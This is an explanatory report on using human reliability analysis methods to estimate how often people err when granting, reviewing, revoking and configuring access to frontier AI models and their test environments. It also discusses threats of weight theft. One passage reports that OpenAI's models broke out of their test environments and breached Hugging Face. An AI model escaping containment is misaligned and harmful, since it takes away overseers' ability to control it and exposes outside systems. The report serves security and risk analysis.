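# Estimating human error rates in access control for frontier AI systems

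## What an error rate in access control would measure

Human reliability analysis (HRA) is a family of methods for identifying how people may fail at a task and estimating how likely they are to do so. Engineers developed it from the 1960s on for nuclear weapons assembly and nuclear power, where an operator who leaves a valve in the wrong position can do as much damage as a broken pump. AI companies also rely partly on people to protect their most capable models. Someone approves a request for access, a colleague confirms it, and someone must later revoke the access. All of them will sometimes make mistakes. With a trustworthy estimate of how often, a company could tell which step most needs a second check or automation. Whether HRA can supply such an estimate is disputed, and the dispute is hard to follow without knowing exactly what the error rate would measure.

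### What the procedures protect

A frontier model is one that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time. Companies guard its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) most closely of all, because a thief who copies them can run the model without restrictions or monitoring. In a study of how to secure weights, the research organisation RAND (2024) listed only two other things the thief would need. These were computing power, then estimated to cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words), and the model's architecture, which the thief might infer from the weights.

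But access covers much more than weights. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) sorts the access an outside tester may receive into seven types. The shallowest access lets the tester only send queries and read the answers. Deeper types let the tester read the model's internals, alter them, or reach the machines that run the model. The paper, which drew on consultations with 39 experts, rates permission to alter the internals as the riskiest, but finds some risk in every type. Even with access only to a model's answers, a patient user can train an imitation of it.

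Companies also keep internal versions that the public never sees. Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that some of the companies' own staff think those models are too dangerous to release. Selected customers get restricted releases with fewer filters. The AI company Anthropic screens its models' output with classifiers, programs that block dangerous content, and turns them off for some users whom its staff have vetted by hand. Access control also covers test environments, because a company has to contain its models as well as control who can use them. Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that OpenAI missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments before they breached Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

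### The steps that people carry out

METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, compared twelve developers in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Eleven of them had policies on securing model weights. Much of that security starts with someone deciding who should have access. Meta limits access to models at its highest risk level to a small number of experts. Microsoft limits access to the weights of its most capable models to core research and to its safety and security teams. Amazon's engineers must belong to the right permission group and sign in with a hardware token.

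Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the procedure for access to model weights in more detail. An employee who wants access signs in with a physical security key, gives a justification, and needs a second person to authorise the request when it is made. The permission then expires automatically, so nobody can forget to end it, and that step has almost no human error left in it. The quality of the justification, the attention of the second person, and the handling of exceptions still depend on people. Anthropic listed reducing "exceptions and bypasses" to its controls among the work it still had to do.

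Outside testers create more manual work. Hurel and colleagues recommend that their credentials expire automatically, but also that people complete termination checklists, regularly check who still has access, and search for dormant accounts. Anthropic vets trusted customers by looking at whether the organisation is legitimate, whether it has complied with company policies, and how it handles information security. An October 2024 entry in Anthropic's (2023) log of changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for matching safeguards to a model's capabilities, includes a plan to audit its cloud environments regularly for configuration errors.

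The table sets out the human steps, with what would count as one occasion for error in each.

| Step | What a person does | One occasion for error | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granting | Decides whether a request fits the requester's work | Each request | Approves someone from outside the project |
| Second approval | Checks the justification before access opens | Each request that reaches the second person | Approves without reading |
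| Periodic review | Goes through the list of people with access and removes those who no longer need it | Each permission on the list, at each review | Leaves a departed contractor on the list |
| Revocation | Removes a permission when the reason for it ends | Each permission that falls due to end | Never removes it |
| Configuration | Sets the limits of a folder, account or test environment | Each set-up or change | Leaves a test environment with a route to the internet |
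| Vetting | Judges whether an outside tester or customer is trustworthy and secure | Each application | Accepts a false affiliation |

### The vocabulary of human reliability analysis

Sandia National Laboratories wrote the best-known HRA manual, the *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications*, to identify and quantify the potential for human error in plant tasks. Training slides from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) divide HRA into identifying the sources of error, modelling the errors as part of a probabilistic risk assessment, and assigning probabilities to them. A probabilistic risk assessment combines the failure probabilities of equipment and people into the probability of an accident.

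The last phase produces a **human error probability**, or HEP. A textbook chapter, *Quantifying Human Error Probability (HEP)*, defines it as the probability of an error when someone performs a given task. This definition is slightly too narrow for access control, because the main worry about revocation is that nobody does it. A better definition is the chance that a task is done wrongly, or not at all, on one occasion that calls for it. If administrators should have removed 400 permissions last year and missed two, the observed error rate is 2/400, or 0.005.

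The definition also needs a deadline. India's Atomic Energy Regulatory Board (AERB) defines human reliability, the complement of the human error probability (HEP), as the probability of success under given conditions and within a given time interval. An administrator who removes every permission due for removal within a week has an error rate of zero against a seven-day limit but may have a high one against a one-day limit.

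The observed rate is the fraction of past occasions on which an error occurred, while the HEP is the probability of an error on the next occasion. In its glossary of risk terms, the NRC accepts the observed fraction as an estimate of the probability when events are plentiful. When events are rare or have never happened, analysts start from a prior estimate, such as an industry average, and adjust it as evidence comes in.

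An **opportunity** is one occasion on which the error could happen, and the number of opportunities is the denominator of the rate. If a manager approves forty requests with one click, that could count as forty opportunities or one, and the error rate changes fortyfold with the choice. Opportunities for omissions are harder to count, because a log shows which permissions somebody removed but has no entry for the ones that nobody removed. To count the revocations that fell due, an analyst would have to check contract end dates and staff transfers. When the NRC examined whether reports of events at nuclear plants could yield human error probabilities, the procedure needed one worksheet to analyse the reports and a separate one to work out the opportunities for error.

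A **performance-shaping factor** is a condition that raises or lowers an error probability. For example, an approver with a long queue at six in the evening is more likely to grant a bad request, and a form that shows the requester's current project makes that less likely. CESS (2026), a draft Chinese standard on operators' errors at nuclear plants, calls anything that affects how people behave and perform a performance-influencing factor.

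A **human failure event** is the precisely defined failure whose probability an analysis estimates. In the standard from CESS, it is the loss of a component, system or function because someone acted wrongly or did not act. An error is therefore not always a human failure event. If a manager approves the wrong person but the second approver refuses, the manager has made an error, but the function of keeping unauthorised people out has not been lost.

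The way analysts look for these events affects which ones they find. Boring and Joe (2014), in *Task Decomposition in Human Reliability Analysis*, describe the nuclear industry's approach as top-down, meaning that analysts start from hardware failures and ask which of them a person could have triggered. In other fields, specialists work bottom-up. They start from the task, list the opportunities for error, and pick out the ones that matter for risk. For a frontier model, the top-down route would begin with an event such as "someone without current authorisation can read the weights" and work back to the people who could bring it about. The bottom-up route would begin with the steps in the table and produce a longer list, much of it harmless.

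A **latent failure** does no harm until something exposes it. Hurel and colleagues use the term access persistence for access that outlasts its authorised period and that an attacker then exploits. They cite a folder of instructions for fine-tuning Anthropic's models that a contractor left open to anyone, though reporters found no evidence that anybody had misused it. The danger from a latent failure grows with the time it lasts, so a company needs to know that time as well as the error rate. If 1,000 permissions are due to end each year, administrators miss 1% of them, and a flawless review every three months catches the misses, then ten permissions a year stay active for an average of six weeks too long. On a typical day, one or two of these stale permissions would exist. With a yearly review, the error rate would still be 1%, but there would typically be five.

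### Which failures count

People fail to follow an access procedure in four ways. In a slip, someone intends the right action but carries it out wrongly, as when an administrator means to remove one J. Lee from the access list and removes a different J. Lee. In a mistake, someone does what they intended, but the plan was wrong. For example, a reviewer who wrongly believes that contractors may see evaluation data will approve every contractor who asks. In a routine violation, people knowingly skip a step, without wishing to cause harm, because that is how the work gets done. For example, two engineers may approve each other's requests without reading them. In deliberate abuse, someone uses access for a purpose the company forbids, such as copying the weights for a competitor.

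An error rate usually covers slips and mistakes. French, of Manchester Business School, describes early HRA as assessing the probability of errors of omission, where an operator leaves something out, and errors of commission, where the operator does something wrong. An analyst who predicts error rates may leave out routine violations, or allow for them through a factor such as time pressure. An auditor who measures error rates will tend to include them, because an audit finds improper approvals but seldom the reasons for them. The predicted and measured rates for the same step can therefore differ even if both are correct.

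Analysts ordinarily leave deliberate abuse out of error rates, since someone who means to cause a failure does not fail at random. Hurel and colleagues also separate adversarial exploitation from unintentional compromise. This leaves a sizable gap. The security standard that Anthropic put into effect in 2025 covered theft by ordinary insiders but not by "sophisticated" ones, a group that included any insider who had standing access to the systems that process weights or could request temporary access. Those are the people who use the access procedure. An ordinary error rate would measure how often they make mistakes, but not whether one of them might steal.

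### From one occasion to a year

An HEP applies to a single occasion, and a company wants to know about a year, or about the lifetime of a model. If the chance of failure on one opportunity is p, the chance of getting through it without failure is 1 − p. If the opportunities are independent, so that failing at one does not change the chance of failing at the next, the chance of getting through n of them is 1 − p multiplied by itself n times. The chance of at least one failure is whatever remains:

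P(at least one failure) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If p = 0.001 and there are n = 1,000 opportunities for error, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.999^1,000, or about 63%. The expected number of failures is one, but there would be two or three in some years and none in others. The chance of at least one failure drops to roughly 10% if either p or n is ten times smaller, and rises to nearly 100% if either is ten times larger.

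For small p, the chance of at least one error depends almost entirely on the product of p and n, so the number of opportunities matters as much as the error probability. An analyst who knows p but can only guess n to within a factor of ten cannot tell a 10% chance from a 63% one. Published accounts of failures seldom help. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under its scaling policy, it reported four areas where it had fallen short, including evaluations finished three days late. It did not report how many requirements had come due, so a rate cannot be calculated.

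The formula also uses the same p every time, which is often reasonable for equipment. The NRC glossary describes a "bathtub curve", in which a component's failure rate is high at first because of defects, constant for the middle of its life, and then rises as it ages. There is no good reason to expect a long constant period from an approver, whose workload and tools can change in a week. Suppose that 900 of the year's 1,000 approvals take place in quiet periods with p = 0.0001, and the other 100 in the rush before a launch with p = 0.0091. The average is 0.001, and the chance of at least one failure is again about 63%. Someone who had measured only the quiet periods and applied that figure to the whole year would have predicted about 10%. So p need not be constant, as long as the analyst has the average for all the occasions in question, including the rush. The errors must also be independent,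 and they are not when one misread rule produces the same wrong approval fifty times.

There are three views on whether to estimate an error rate for access to frontier models. The first is that the rate should be predicted with HRA. The Energy Institute's *Estimating human error probabilities in quantitative risk assessment* assumes that experts who apply the methods properly can reach credible estimates. The second is that no probability should be assigned, because a person is not a component with a failure rate. French recounts that early HRA treated people as components. The third is that errors and opportunities for error should be measured directly, with predictions used only to rank the steps that need attention, because the NRC itself says that HRA adds uncertainty to risk assessments mainly for lack of good data.

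## The case for predicting error rates with human reliability analysis

Companies that protect frontier models already act on assumptions about human error. A company that lets one reviewer decide on access requests assumes that the reviewer rarely approves an improper one. A company that checks its access lists every quarter assumes that few stale permissions build up between checks. These assumptions are often unwritten. Proponents of HRA argue that if an assumed error rate guides the decision anyway, the company should state it and show where it came from.

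A company's decision sometimes implies an error rate that can be calculated. Suppose that 20 improper requests reach a reviewer each year, that approving one would cost the company $1 million on average, and that a second reviewer who caught every mistake would cost $20,000 a year. If p is the chance that the first reviewer approves an improper request, the expected yearly loss without a second reviewer is 20 × p × $1 million, which equals $20,000 when p is 0.001. A company that accepts these estimates and still relies on one reviewer is acting as if that person approves fewer than one improper request in a thousand. Its managers may never have considered that rate, and some might not believe it.

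Other people can check an analyst's explicit estimate, which they can't do with the managers' guess. A head of security who thinks the estimate is too low can look up which conditions the analyst left out, add one, and see how much the result changes. When the NRC developed IDHEAS, its recent family of HRA methods, its stated goals included smaller differences between analysts and better "transparency and traceability". None of this establishes that the analyst's estimate would be closer to the truth than the guess. That depends on how well the methods predict.

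Proponents also want to include people and equipment in the same risk calculation. A company deciding whether to automate the expiry of permissions has to compare a program's failure rate with an administrator's, which requires an estimate for both. Leaving people out of a risk assessment amounts to assuming that they never fail. Kelly and Boring (2009), in *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)*, a set of course slides for NRC staff, cite a 1985 study that attributed 50 to 70% of the risk at nuclear plants to people. This is a reason to want predictions of human error, but it isn't evidence that anyone can make them accurately.

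### From weapons assembly to nuclear plants

Sandia National Laboratories, which designs and tests parts of American nuclear weapons, studied human error in aircraft weapons systems in the 1950s. In 1962, Sandia's Alan Swain presented the first formal human reliability analysis (HRA) method, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), at a meeting of the Human Factors Society. *Fifty Years of THERP and Human Reliability Analysis* (Boring, 2012), which draws on interviews with Swain, describes how he and his colleagues collected data on human performance through the 1960s for a Sandia "error rate bank", mainly to support the reliability of weapons assembly.

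Swain wanted to predict how often people would fail at tasks that nobody had measured. This was unusual at the time, when human factors researchers mostly measured how people performed with one particular design so that they could improve it. There was no broad collection of data for such predictions, so he had to take figures gathered in some settings and apply them to others. Boring notes that this challenged psychologists' assumptions about how widely their findings would apply. Anyone who wants to apply HRA to frontier models today has to do the same, with even greater differences between the settings.

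By 1975 Swain had set out how to use THERP for nuclear plants, as part of WASH-1400, a large American study of reactor risk. After the meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, a refined version became central to how the NRC assesses plant safety, and the final edition of the Sandia handbook came out in 1983. Most later methods kept THERP's main ideas, including performance-shaping factors and human error probabilities. Xing and Chang (2018), in *Use of IDHEAS General Methodology to Incorporate Human Performance Data*, count about fifty methods worldwide. Four of them, THERP, HEART, SPAR-H and IDHEAS-ECA, cover most of the ways analysts estimate error probabilities.

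### THERP: splitting the task into steps

*Review of human reliability assessment methods* (Bell and Holroyd, 2009), a survey for Britain's workplace safety regulator, lists six stages in THERP. The analyst breaks a task into small steps, gives each step a nominal error probability (a starting value for ordinary conditions), adjusts it for the actual conditions, allows for dependence between steps, draws the result as an event tree, and calculates the chance that the whole task fails.

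Suppose an administrator has to revoke a departed contractor's access. The steps might be to read the name on a list of leavers, find the matching account, and remove it. For each step, the analyst searches the handbook for the most similar action. The handbook's 1980 draft, from Sandia National Laboratories, has tables for reading meters, responding to alarms and operating valves. One table gives the probability that an operator following a written procedure skips a particular valve in a sequence, which is probably the handbook's closest match to an administrator skipping a name on a list.

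Say the analyst settles on nominal probabilities of 0.003 for reading the name, 0.003 for finding the account and 0.001 for removing it. (These are illustrations and do not come from the handbook.) The administrator is in a hurry, and the analyst judges that this doubles each of them, to 0.006, 0.006 and 0.002. The event tree then branches at every step into success and failure, and the task can fail along three paths:

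- The administrator misreads the name: 0.006.
- The administrator reads the name correctly but finds the wrong account: 0.994 × 0.006 = 0.00596.
- The administrator gets both of those right but fails to remove the account: 0.994 × 0.994 × 0.002 = 0.00198.

The total is 0.0139, or about one failure in 72 revocations. Adding the three probabilities gives 0.014, nearly the same. The handbook allows this shortcut when every probability is 0.01 or less. The shortcut becomes less accurate as the probabilities grow. With three steps at 0.1 each, the sum is 0.3 and the exact answer is 0.271.

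THERP also puts more weight than most methods on recovery, the chance that someone notices an error and corrects it in time. If a nightly report lists leavers who still have accounts, and somebody acts on it nine times out of ten, the failure rate falls from 0.0139 to 0.0014. All these figures assume that an error at one step doesn't change the chance of error at the next. If it does, the analyst replaces the later probability with a higher one, using equations in the handbook.

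According to the 1980 draft, THERP's probabilities "should be adequate" for weighing different equipment, procedures and practices within one plant, and for "gross comparisons" among plants. By that standard, an analyst could use THERP to judge that the nightly report is worth having, but should be more careful about claiming a rate of one failure in 72. Even for this limited use, assessors need one or two weeks of training, and Swain published a shorter version in 1987 because the full method needed a team of experts and a lot of their time.

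### HEART: a starting rate for the whole task

The British engineer Jerry Williams proposed the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique (HEART) in 1985. The analyst matches the whole task, rather than its separate steps, to the closest of nine generic task types and uses that type's nominal error probability. For eight of the types, the probability ranges from 0.55 for the least reliable kind of work down to 0.00002. The ninth type is for tasks that fit none of the others.

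The analyst then goes through a list of 38 error-producing conditions, which is HEART's term for performance-shaping factors that make errors more likely. Each has a multiplier, the most by which it might raise the error rate. Bell and Williams (2016), in *Consolidation of the HEART Human Reliability Assessment Principles*, give about 17 for unfamiliarity with the task and about 11 for time pressure, but only 1.4 for boredom. Few people work under the worst possible time pressure, so the analyst also judges what proportion of the full effect applies, from 0 to 1. The formula is:

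HEP = nominal probability × [(M₁ − 1) × A₁ + 1] × [(M₂ − 1) × A₂ + 1] × …

Here M is a condition's multiplier and A is the assessed proportion. The bracket equals 1 when A is 0, so the condition doesn't change the estimated error rate, and it rises to the full multiplier when A is 1. Time pressure, with a multiplier of 11 and a proportion of 0.5, gives (11 − 1) × 0.5 + 1 = 6.

Bell and Williams reviewed thirty years of research and kept 32 of the 38 conditions unchanged. They raised the multipliers for the other six and added two conditions that apply to people who approve access requests. Distraction or interruption can multiply the error rate by up to 4. Time of day can multiply it by up to 2.4, with people most reliable at around 4 p.m. and least reliable at around 3 a.m. An analyst could use the time-of-day multiplier to estimate how much a company would reduce errors by holding overnight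 requests until the reviewer is back at work.

HEART is quick, and each condition has its own bracket in the formula, so an analyst can see which one raises the estimated error rate most, which is the "reduction" part of the method's name. But every result depends on the analyst's judgement of the task type and the proportions, and the formula has no check on either.

### SPAR-H: two starting rates and eight conditions

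The NRC uses a simplified descendant of THERP called SPAR-H, which analysts complete on worksheets. It has only two starting (nominal) error probabilities, 0.01 for diagnosis, which covers monitoring, interpreting and deciding, and 0.001 for actions such as operating equipment. If a task needs both, the analyst adds them, so judging an access request and then entering the decision would start at 0.011.

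The analyst next rates eight performance-shaping factors, among them the available time, the complexity of the task and the quality of the procedures. Each rating has a multiplier, and the analyst multiplies the starting rate by all of them. Several bad conditions together can push the answer past 1, which no probability can exceed. Suppose a diagnosis takes place under three adverse conditions with multipliers of 10, 5 and 5. Their product is 250, and 0.01 × 250 is 2.5. When three or more factors are adverse, SPAR-H analysts therefore use a corrected formula, in which N is the nominal probability and M is the product of the multipliers:

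HEP = (N × M) / (N × (M − 1) + 1)

In this case the correction gives 2.5 / 3.49, or about 0.72. It multiplies the odds of failure (the chance of failing divided by the chance of succeeding) instead of the probability. The odds can rise without limit while the probability stays below 1. When N and M are small, the correction makes almost no difference.

In the NRC's guidance, the analyst's last two steps are to account for dependence on earlier failures and then to apply a minimum value, so that many favourable ratings can't produce an unrealistically small probability.

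SPAR-H's categories come from nuclear reactors, so people who use it elsewhere have to translate them. Boring, Park and Ulrich (2019), in *Crosswalk of Human Reliability Methods for Offshore Oil Incidents*, applied it to the 2010 blowout that destroyed the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig. They defined three human failure events: the crew failed to notice oil and gas entering the well, failed to seal the well, and failed to disconnect the rig. SPAR-H has separate worksheets for reactors that are producing power and reactors that are shut down. They used the first because mistakes during drilling can quickly become serious.

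They analyzed in retrospect how likely a failure had been, given everything investigators later learned about the conditions. An AI company could do the same after a wrong approval. If the estimate were close to 1, the conditions would have led almost any reviewer to the same mistake, and replacing the reviewer would not help much. For a disaster like Deepwater Horizon, Boring and colleagues expect most methods to give a figure near 1. They warn that this figure would be far too high as a forecast for ordinary operations, since forecasters do not normally assume that everything goes wrong at once.

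### IDHEAS-ECA: errors of thought and running out of time

Analysts using different methods got different results, and so did different analysts using the same method. Xing and Chang say this is why the NRC began the IDHEAS family. *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)* (Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra, 2022) presents the version that the agency uses to evaluate events.

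An analyst who uses IDHEAS-ECA calculates two probabilities and combines them. Pc is the chance that people make an error although they have enough time. Pt is the chance that they need more time than they have. The task succeeds only if neither happens, so:

HEP = 1 − (1 − Pc) × (1 − Pt)

To find Pc, the analyst considers five mental functions that a task may require. Applied to the reviewer of an access request, they might look like this:

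| Function | What the reviewer does | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Reads the request and notices what it covers | Overlooks that the folder contains model weights |
| Understanding | Works out whether the requester's project needs the access | Believes that a finished project is still running |
| Decision-making | Approves, refuses or asks for more information | Approves a doubtful request to avoid delaying a launch |
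| Action execution | Enters the decision | Clicks "approve" on the wrong request |
| Coordination between teams | Checks the requester's status with the personnel department | Never receives the message that the requester has left |

The analyst estimates the probability of each failure assuming the earlier functions succeeded, to avoid counting one mistake twice. If each of the five probabilities were 0.002, Pc would be 1 − 0.998⁵, or about 0.01.

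Each of these probabilities starts from a base value that depends on how familiar the situation is, how good the information is and how complex the task is. The analyst then adjusts it for up to 17 other factors, such as training or interruptions. IDHEAS-ECA combines these adjustments differently from HEART. Suppose two conditions apply in full, and on their own they would multiply the error rate by 11 and by 3. In HEART the analyst multiplies the two numbers, which makes the error rate 33 times higher, while in IDHEAS-ECA the analyst adds the increases, 10 and 2, to 1, which makes it 13 times higher. A single bad condition has the same effect in both methods, so this difference matters only when several apply at once, as they might in the days before a model launch.

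Pt needs two estimates, the time available and the time required, each with a spread. In a reactor, engineers calculate the available time from the physics of the plant. For revoking access, a company can set a deadline. For example, it might allow 24 hours for a revocation that typically takes 8. The NRC recommends a lognormal distribution for the time required, a lopsided curve in which a few people take much longer than most. It offers a standard spread based on control-room actions, under which the slowest 5% take at least 1.6 times as long as the typical case. With that spread, the chance of missing the deadline is about 0.00004. But time zones, holidays and misrouted tickets may delay revocations. If the slowest 5% took at least three times as long as the typical case, the chance would be 0.05. Pt would then be five times a Pc of 0.01, and the total would be nearly 0.06.

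The NRC cautions that the control-room spread may be too optimistic for work elsewhere in a plant. Applying it to office work would be even riskier, but a company with timestamped tickets could measure its own spread.

Time pressure counts toward Pc because people who hurry make more mistakes. If an administrator rushes and removes the wrong account, that error counts toward Pc, while finishing the work correctly but a day late counts toward Pt.

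Analysts can also allow for recovery from an error, but the NRC requires a way back to the point of failure, a cue that something has gone wrong, a person responsible for noticing the cue, and enough time to act. Access errors that look alike can differ on these conditions. If a reviewer wrongly lets someone query a model, a colleague can end the access the next morning with little lost, but if the person was allowed to download the weights, it may be too late to recover.

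The lowest base values are meant to represent what a crew with supervision and peer checking can achieve. An analyst who starts from one of these values and then gives further credit for a second approver may count the same protection twice. These values are probably too low for a reviewer who works alone.

IDHEAS-ECA takes the most work of the four methods and leaves the fullest record. Analysts must give a reason on the worksheet for each factor they set aside. The NRC considers the method feasible to use outside the nuclear field.

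### One reviewer and twenty improper requests

HEART needs the least information, so it is the easiest to try on a real access decision. A reviewer receives 20 improper requests each year, and approving any of them is an error.

HEART has a generic task type for restoring a system to its original state, or shifting it to a new one, by following procedures with some checking. Its nominal probability is 0.003. A reviewer who works through written criteria does something similar. The analyst finds that the reviewer is somewhat short of time (multiplier 11, proportion 0.1) and fairly new to the job (multiplier 3, proportion 0.2). The calculation is:

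0.003 × [(11 − 1) × 0.1 + 1] × [(3 − 1) × 0.2 + 1] = 0.003 × 2 × 1.4 = 0.0084

The reviewer would approve about one improper request in 119. If the reviewer receives 20 improper requests a year and the errors are independent, the chance of approving at least one that year is 1 − (1 − 0.0084)²⁰, or about 16%.

Because approving requests is often routine, another analyst might choose HEART's task type for routine, highly practised, rapid work that takes relatively little skill. Its nominal error probability is 0.02. With the same two conditions, the error probability is 0.02 × 2.8 = 0.056 per request, and the chance of at least one wrong approval in a year rises to about 68%.

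Both analysts did the arithmetic correctly, and they agree about the reviewer's workload and experience. They disagree only about which task description fits, and neither was written for access review. One covers moving a system into a new state by following a procedure, and the other covers quick work that needs little skill. Neither involves judging whether someone's reasons are good enough. The choice between them multiplies the estimate by 6.7, more than the shortage of time and the lack of experience do together. The gap between 16% and 68% therefore reflects how poorly the task types cover access control rather than anything about the reviewer.

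In the second calculation, the task type already describes the work as rapid and highly practised. An analyst who adds inexperience contradicts that description, and one who adds a shortage of time may count speed twice. The table shows how the result changes with these choices.

| Task type | Conditions applied (proportion) | Error rate per improper request | Chance of at least one in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
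| Following procedures, 0.003 | Inexperience (0.2) | 0.0042 | 8% |
| Following procedures, 0.003 | Time shortage (0.1), inexperience (0.2) | 0.0084 | 16% |
| Following procedures, 0.003 | Time shortage (0.4), inexperience (0.2) | 0.021 | 35% |
| Routine work, 0.02 | None | 0.020 | 33% |
| Routine work, 0.02 | Time shortage (0.1) | 0.040 | 56% |
| Routine work, 0.02 | Time shortage (0.1), inexperience (0.2) | 0.056 | 68% |

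The result also depends on the proportions the analyst chooses. If the analyst puts the shortage of time at 0.4 instead of 0.1, the procedural task type gives about the same result as the routine type with no adverse conditions.

The number of improper requests is uncertain too. A company knows how many requests its reviewer refused, but those the reviewer wrongly approved look like proper requests in the log. The count of 20 therefore has to come from an audit or a guess.

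An analyst who likes neither task type could use SPAR-H, whose starting rate of 0.011 falls between the two and gives about a 20% chance of at least one failure in a year before any adjustment. SPAR-H also comes from work in nuclear plants, so it does not independently confirm the other estimates. Another option is to ask people who know the job to estimate the rate. Boring and colleagues reproduce a scale for this from ATHEANA, a method that relies on expert judgement. It puts a person who would "infrequently" fail at about 0.1 and one who is "unlikely" to fail at about 0.01. For 20 improper requests a year, these rates give an 88% and an 18% chance of at least one failure. Experts who use such a scale are at least judging the actual job of reviewing access requests, though they may disagree about which word to choose.

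### What proponents can still claim

A wide range of estimates can be enough to make a decision. Hiring the second reviewer, who costs $20,000 a year, was worthwhile if the first reviewer's error rate was above 0.001. Every rate in the table is above that, so the two analysts can disagree about the task type and still agree that the company should hire someone. If the company had put the cost of a wrong approval at $100,000, the threshold would have been 0.01, which is between the analysts' estimates of 0.0084 and 0.056. The decision would then have depended on which task type was right, and the analysts would have known that they needed to find that out.

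Giving the reviewer enough time halves the error rate per request for either task type, from 0.0084 to 0.0042 or from 0.056 to 0.028. The halving depends on HEART's multiplier for time shortage and the analyst's proportion being about right, but not on the starting rate. The yearly chance of error also halves in the first case, from 16% to 8%, but falls by less in the second, from 68% to 43%.

Proponents would also say that a poor fit is a reason to extend the methods, as other industries have done. Bell and Williams insist that HEART was never specific to nuclear power, and they cite a version tailored to railways. The Norwegian research council and the state oil company sponsored Petro-HRA after analysts in the oil industry had found that existing methods gave unreasonably high error rates or that analysts using them disagreed too much. Petro-HRA keeps the structure of SPAR-H, adjusts the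 factors and multipliers to drilling and production, and adds guidance on identifying human failure events.

For frontier models, the equivalent would be a task type such as "judges whether a written justification fits the requester's current work, with the staff directory available". Writing the description is easy, but giving it a nominal error probability is harder. The most direct way to estimate that probability would be to send reviewers improper requests on purpose and count how many they approve.

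## The case against giving human error a probability

Several critics of HRA would object even to an error probability a company had measured with test requests. The count would be accurate, but in their view it would describe only those requests, and the reviewers' next serious mistake would come from a situation nobody had thought to test. Their reasons differ, and some of their objections apply much more strongly to one step of access control than to another.

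### Treating people as components

Ed Dougherty, an American reliability engineer, called for a second generation of HRA methods in 1990. In *Context and human reliability analysis* (1993), he complained that hardly anyone had listened. He accepted that THERP suits slips, but thought it assumes too readily that a task is as reliable as the separate actions in it. THERP also gives analysts no rule for how finely to divide a task. If one analyst splits a revocation into three actions, each with an error probability of 0.003, the total is about 0.009. If another splits the same work into six actions and finds 0.003 for each, the total is about 0.018, although the administrator does nothing differently.

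Dougherty also objected to methods that estimate the chance of failure only by comparing the time people have with the time they usually need. These methods ignore almost everything else about the situation, and their estimates shrink implausibly fast as the available time grows. The time calculation in IDHEAS-ECA can go wrong in the same way. If the company in the earlier example extends its deadline for revocations from 24 to 48 hours, the chance of missing it falls from 0.00004 to less than one in ten billion, even though a long weekend could easily delay the work for three days. Dougherty mentions an analyst who dealt with this problem by declaring 0.00001 the lowest credible value. IDHEAS-ECA keeps its totals believable by adding a separate probability for errors of thought.

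The criticism that early methods ignore context is only partly fair. THERP already included performance-shaping factors, and Dougherty grants that Swain wrote more about such influences than most. He also agrees with Swain that when procedures govern the work, analysts have to start from them to find the likely errors.

In the Nuclear Energy Agency's *Establishing the Appropriate Attributes in Current Human Reliability Assessment Techniques* (2015), experts from member countries compared twelve methods. They counted THERP's wide range of error types as a strength and its limited treatment of how people understand a situation and decide what to do as a weakness. Dougherty's objection is weakest for an administrator revoking access, who mostly follows steps someone else has set. It is stronger when a reviewer has to decide whether a request makes sense.

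### Errors that the situation produces

Erik Hollnagel, a leading safety researcher, raises the deeper objection that human performance constantly varies with the situation, and that this variation produces both the things that go well and the things people later call errors. *Human Reliability Analysis* (French, Bedford and colleagues, 2011), a critique written for managers, adopts his point that errors are not a separate class of behaviour. If so, it is hard to say what the nominal probability in a method such as HEART refers to.

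NEA's experts also use this disagreement to distinguish two generations of methods. The first treats failures as largely random, with conditions making them more or less likely, while the second holds that failures happen mostly because a particular situation misleads people. The second view may be closer to how real accidents happen. *New methods for human reliability analysis* describes real events as decidedly different in character from what analysts' calculations produce.

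Suppose a company reorganises its teams and the staff directory is out of date for a few weeks. Almost any reviewer who checks requests against the directory will approve people who have left the project. The error probability for such requests might be 0.5 in those weeks and 0.001 in the rest of the year, so neither figure is a fixed property of the reviewer.

An HRA analyst can reply that the two figures still have an average. If the directory is wrong for 5% of the improper requests, then:

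HEP = 0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.026

The calculation is useful because it shows that 96% of the expected errors come from the out-of-date directory. Halving the time that the directory is wrong would roughly halve the error rate, whereas training reviewers to make half as many mistakes in ordinary conditions would cut it by only 2%. But an analyst who had never thought of the directory would have reported an error rate of 0.001. So the reply works only as far as analysts can list the misleading situations and judge how often they occur.

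ATHEANA, a second-generation method, gives analysts a scheme to search for such situations. It meets the objection about context better than THERP does, but it supplies no error probabilities, because each scenario may be unique. NEA's experts add that outsiders can't easily trace how an analysis reached its result. ATHEANA also has no list of separate factors, so a company choosing between safeguards can't easily tell how much improving one factor would change the result.

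Hollnagel's objection also applies to his own method, the Cognitive Reliability and Error Analysis Method (CREAM). CREAM distinguishes failures in observing, interpreting, planning and carrying out, and it treats working conditions as connected instead of adding them up one by one. But its detailed version starts from a nominal probability for each kind of failure and multiplies it by factors for the conditions. CREAM also has a quicker, basic version. In a test described in *Human Reliability Analysis* (Adhikari, Bayley and colleagues, 2009), the longer project report behind the critique for managers, two researchers applied both versions to the same case and got inconsistent answers.

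IDHEAS has the same basic structure as CREAM. It includes five mental functions, which addresses the complaint that HRA neglects thinking, but it still starts from base error probabilities. An analyst applying it to access requests would get little help from those numbers in noticing the out-of-date directory.

### Who decides that it was an error

Operators at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio broke an emergency procedure that no plant had ever used. They believed another plan would make the procedure's drastic step unnecessary, and the plan worked. According to Dougherty, the regulator judged the violation unsafe and kept the plant shut for 14 months, while the company that ran it rewrote the procedure to match what the operators had done. He concludes that they had committed an unsafe act but not an error.

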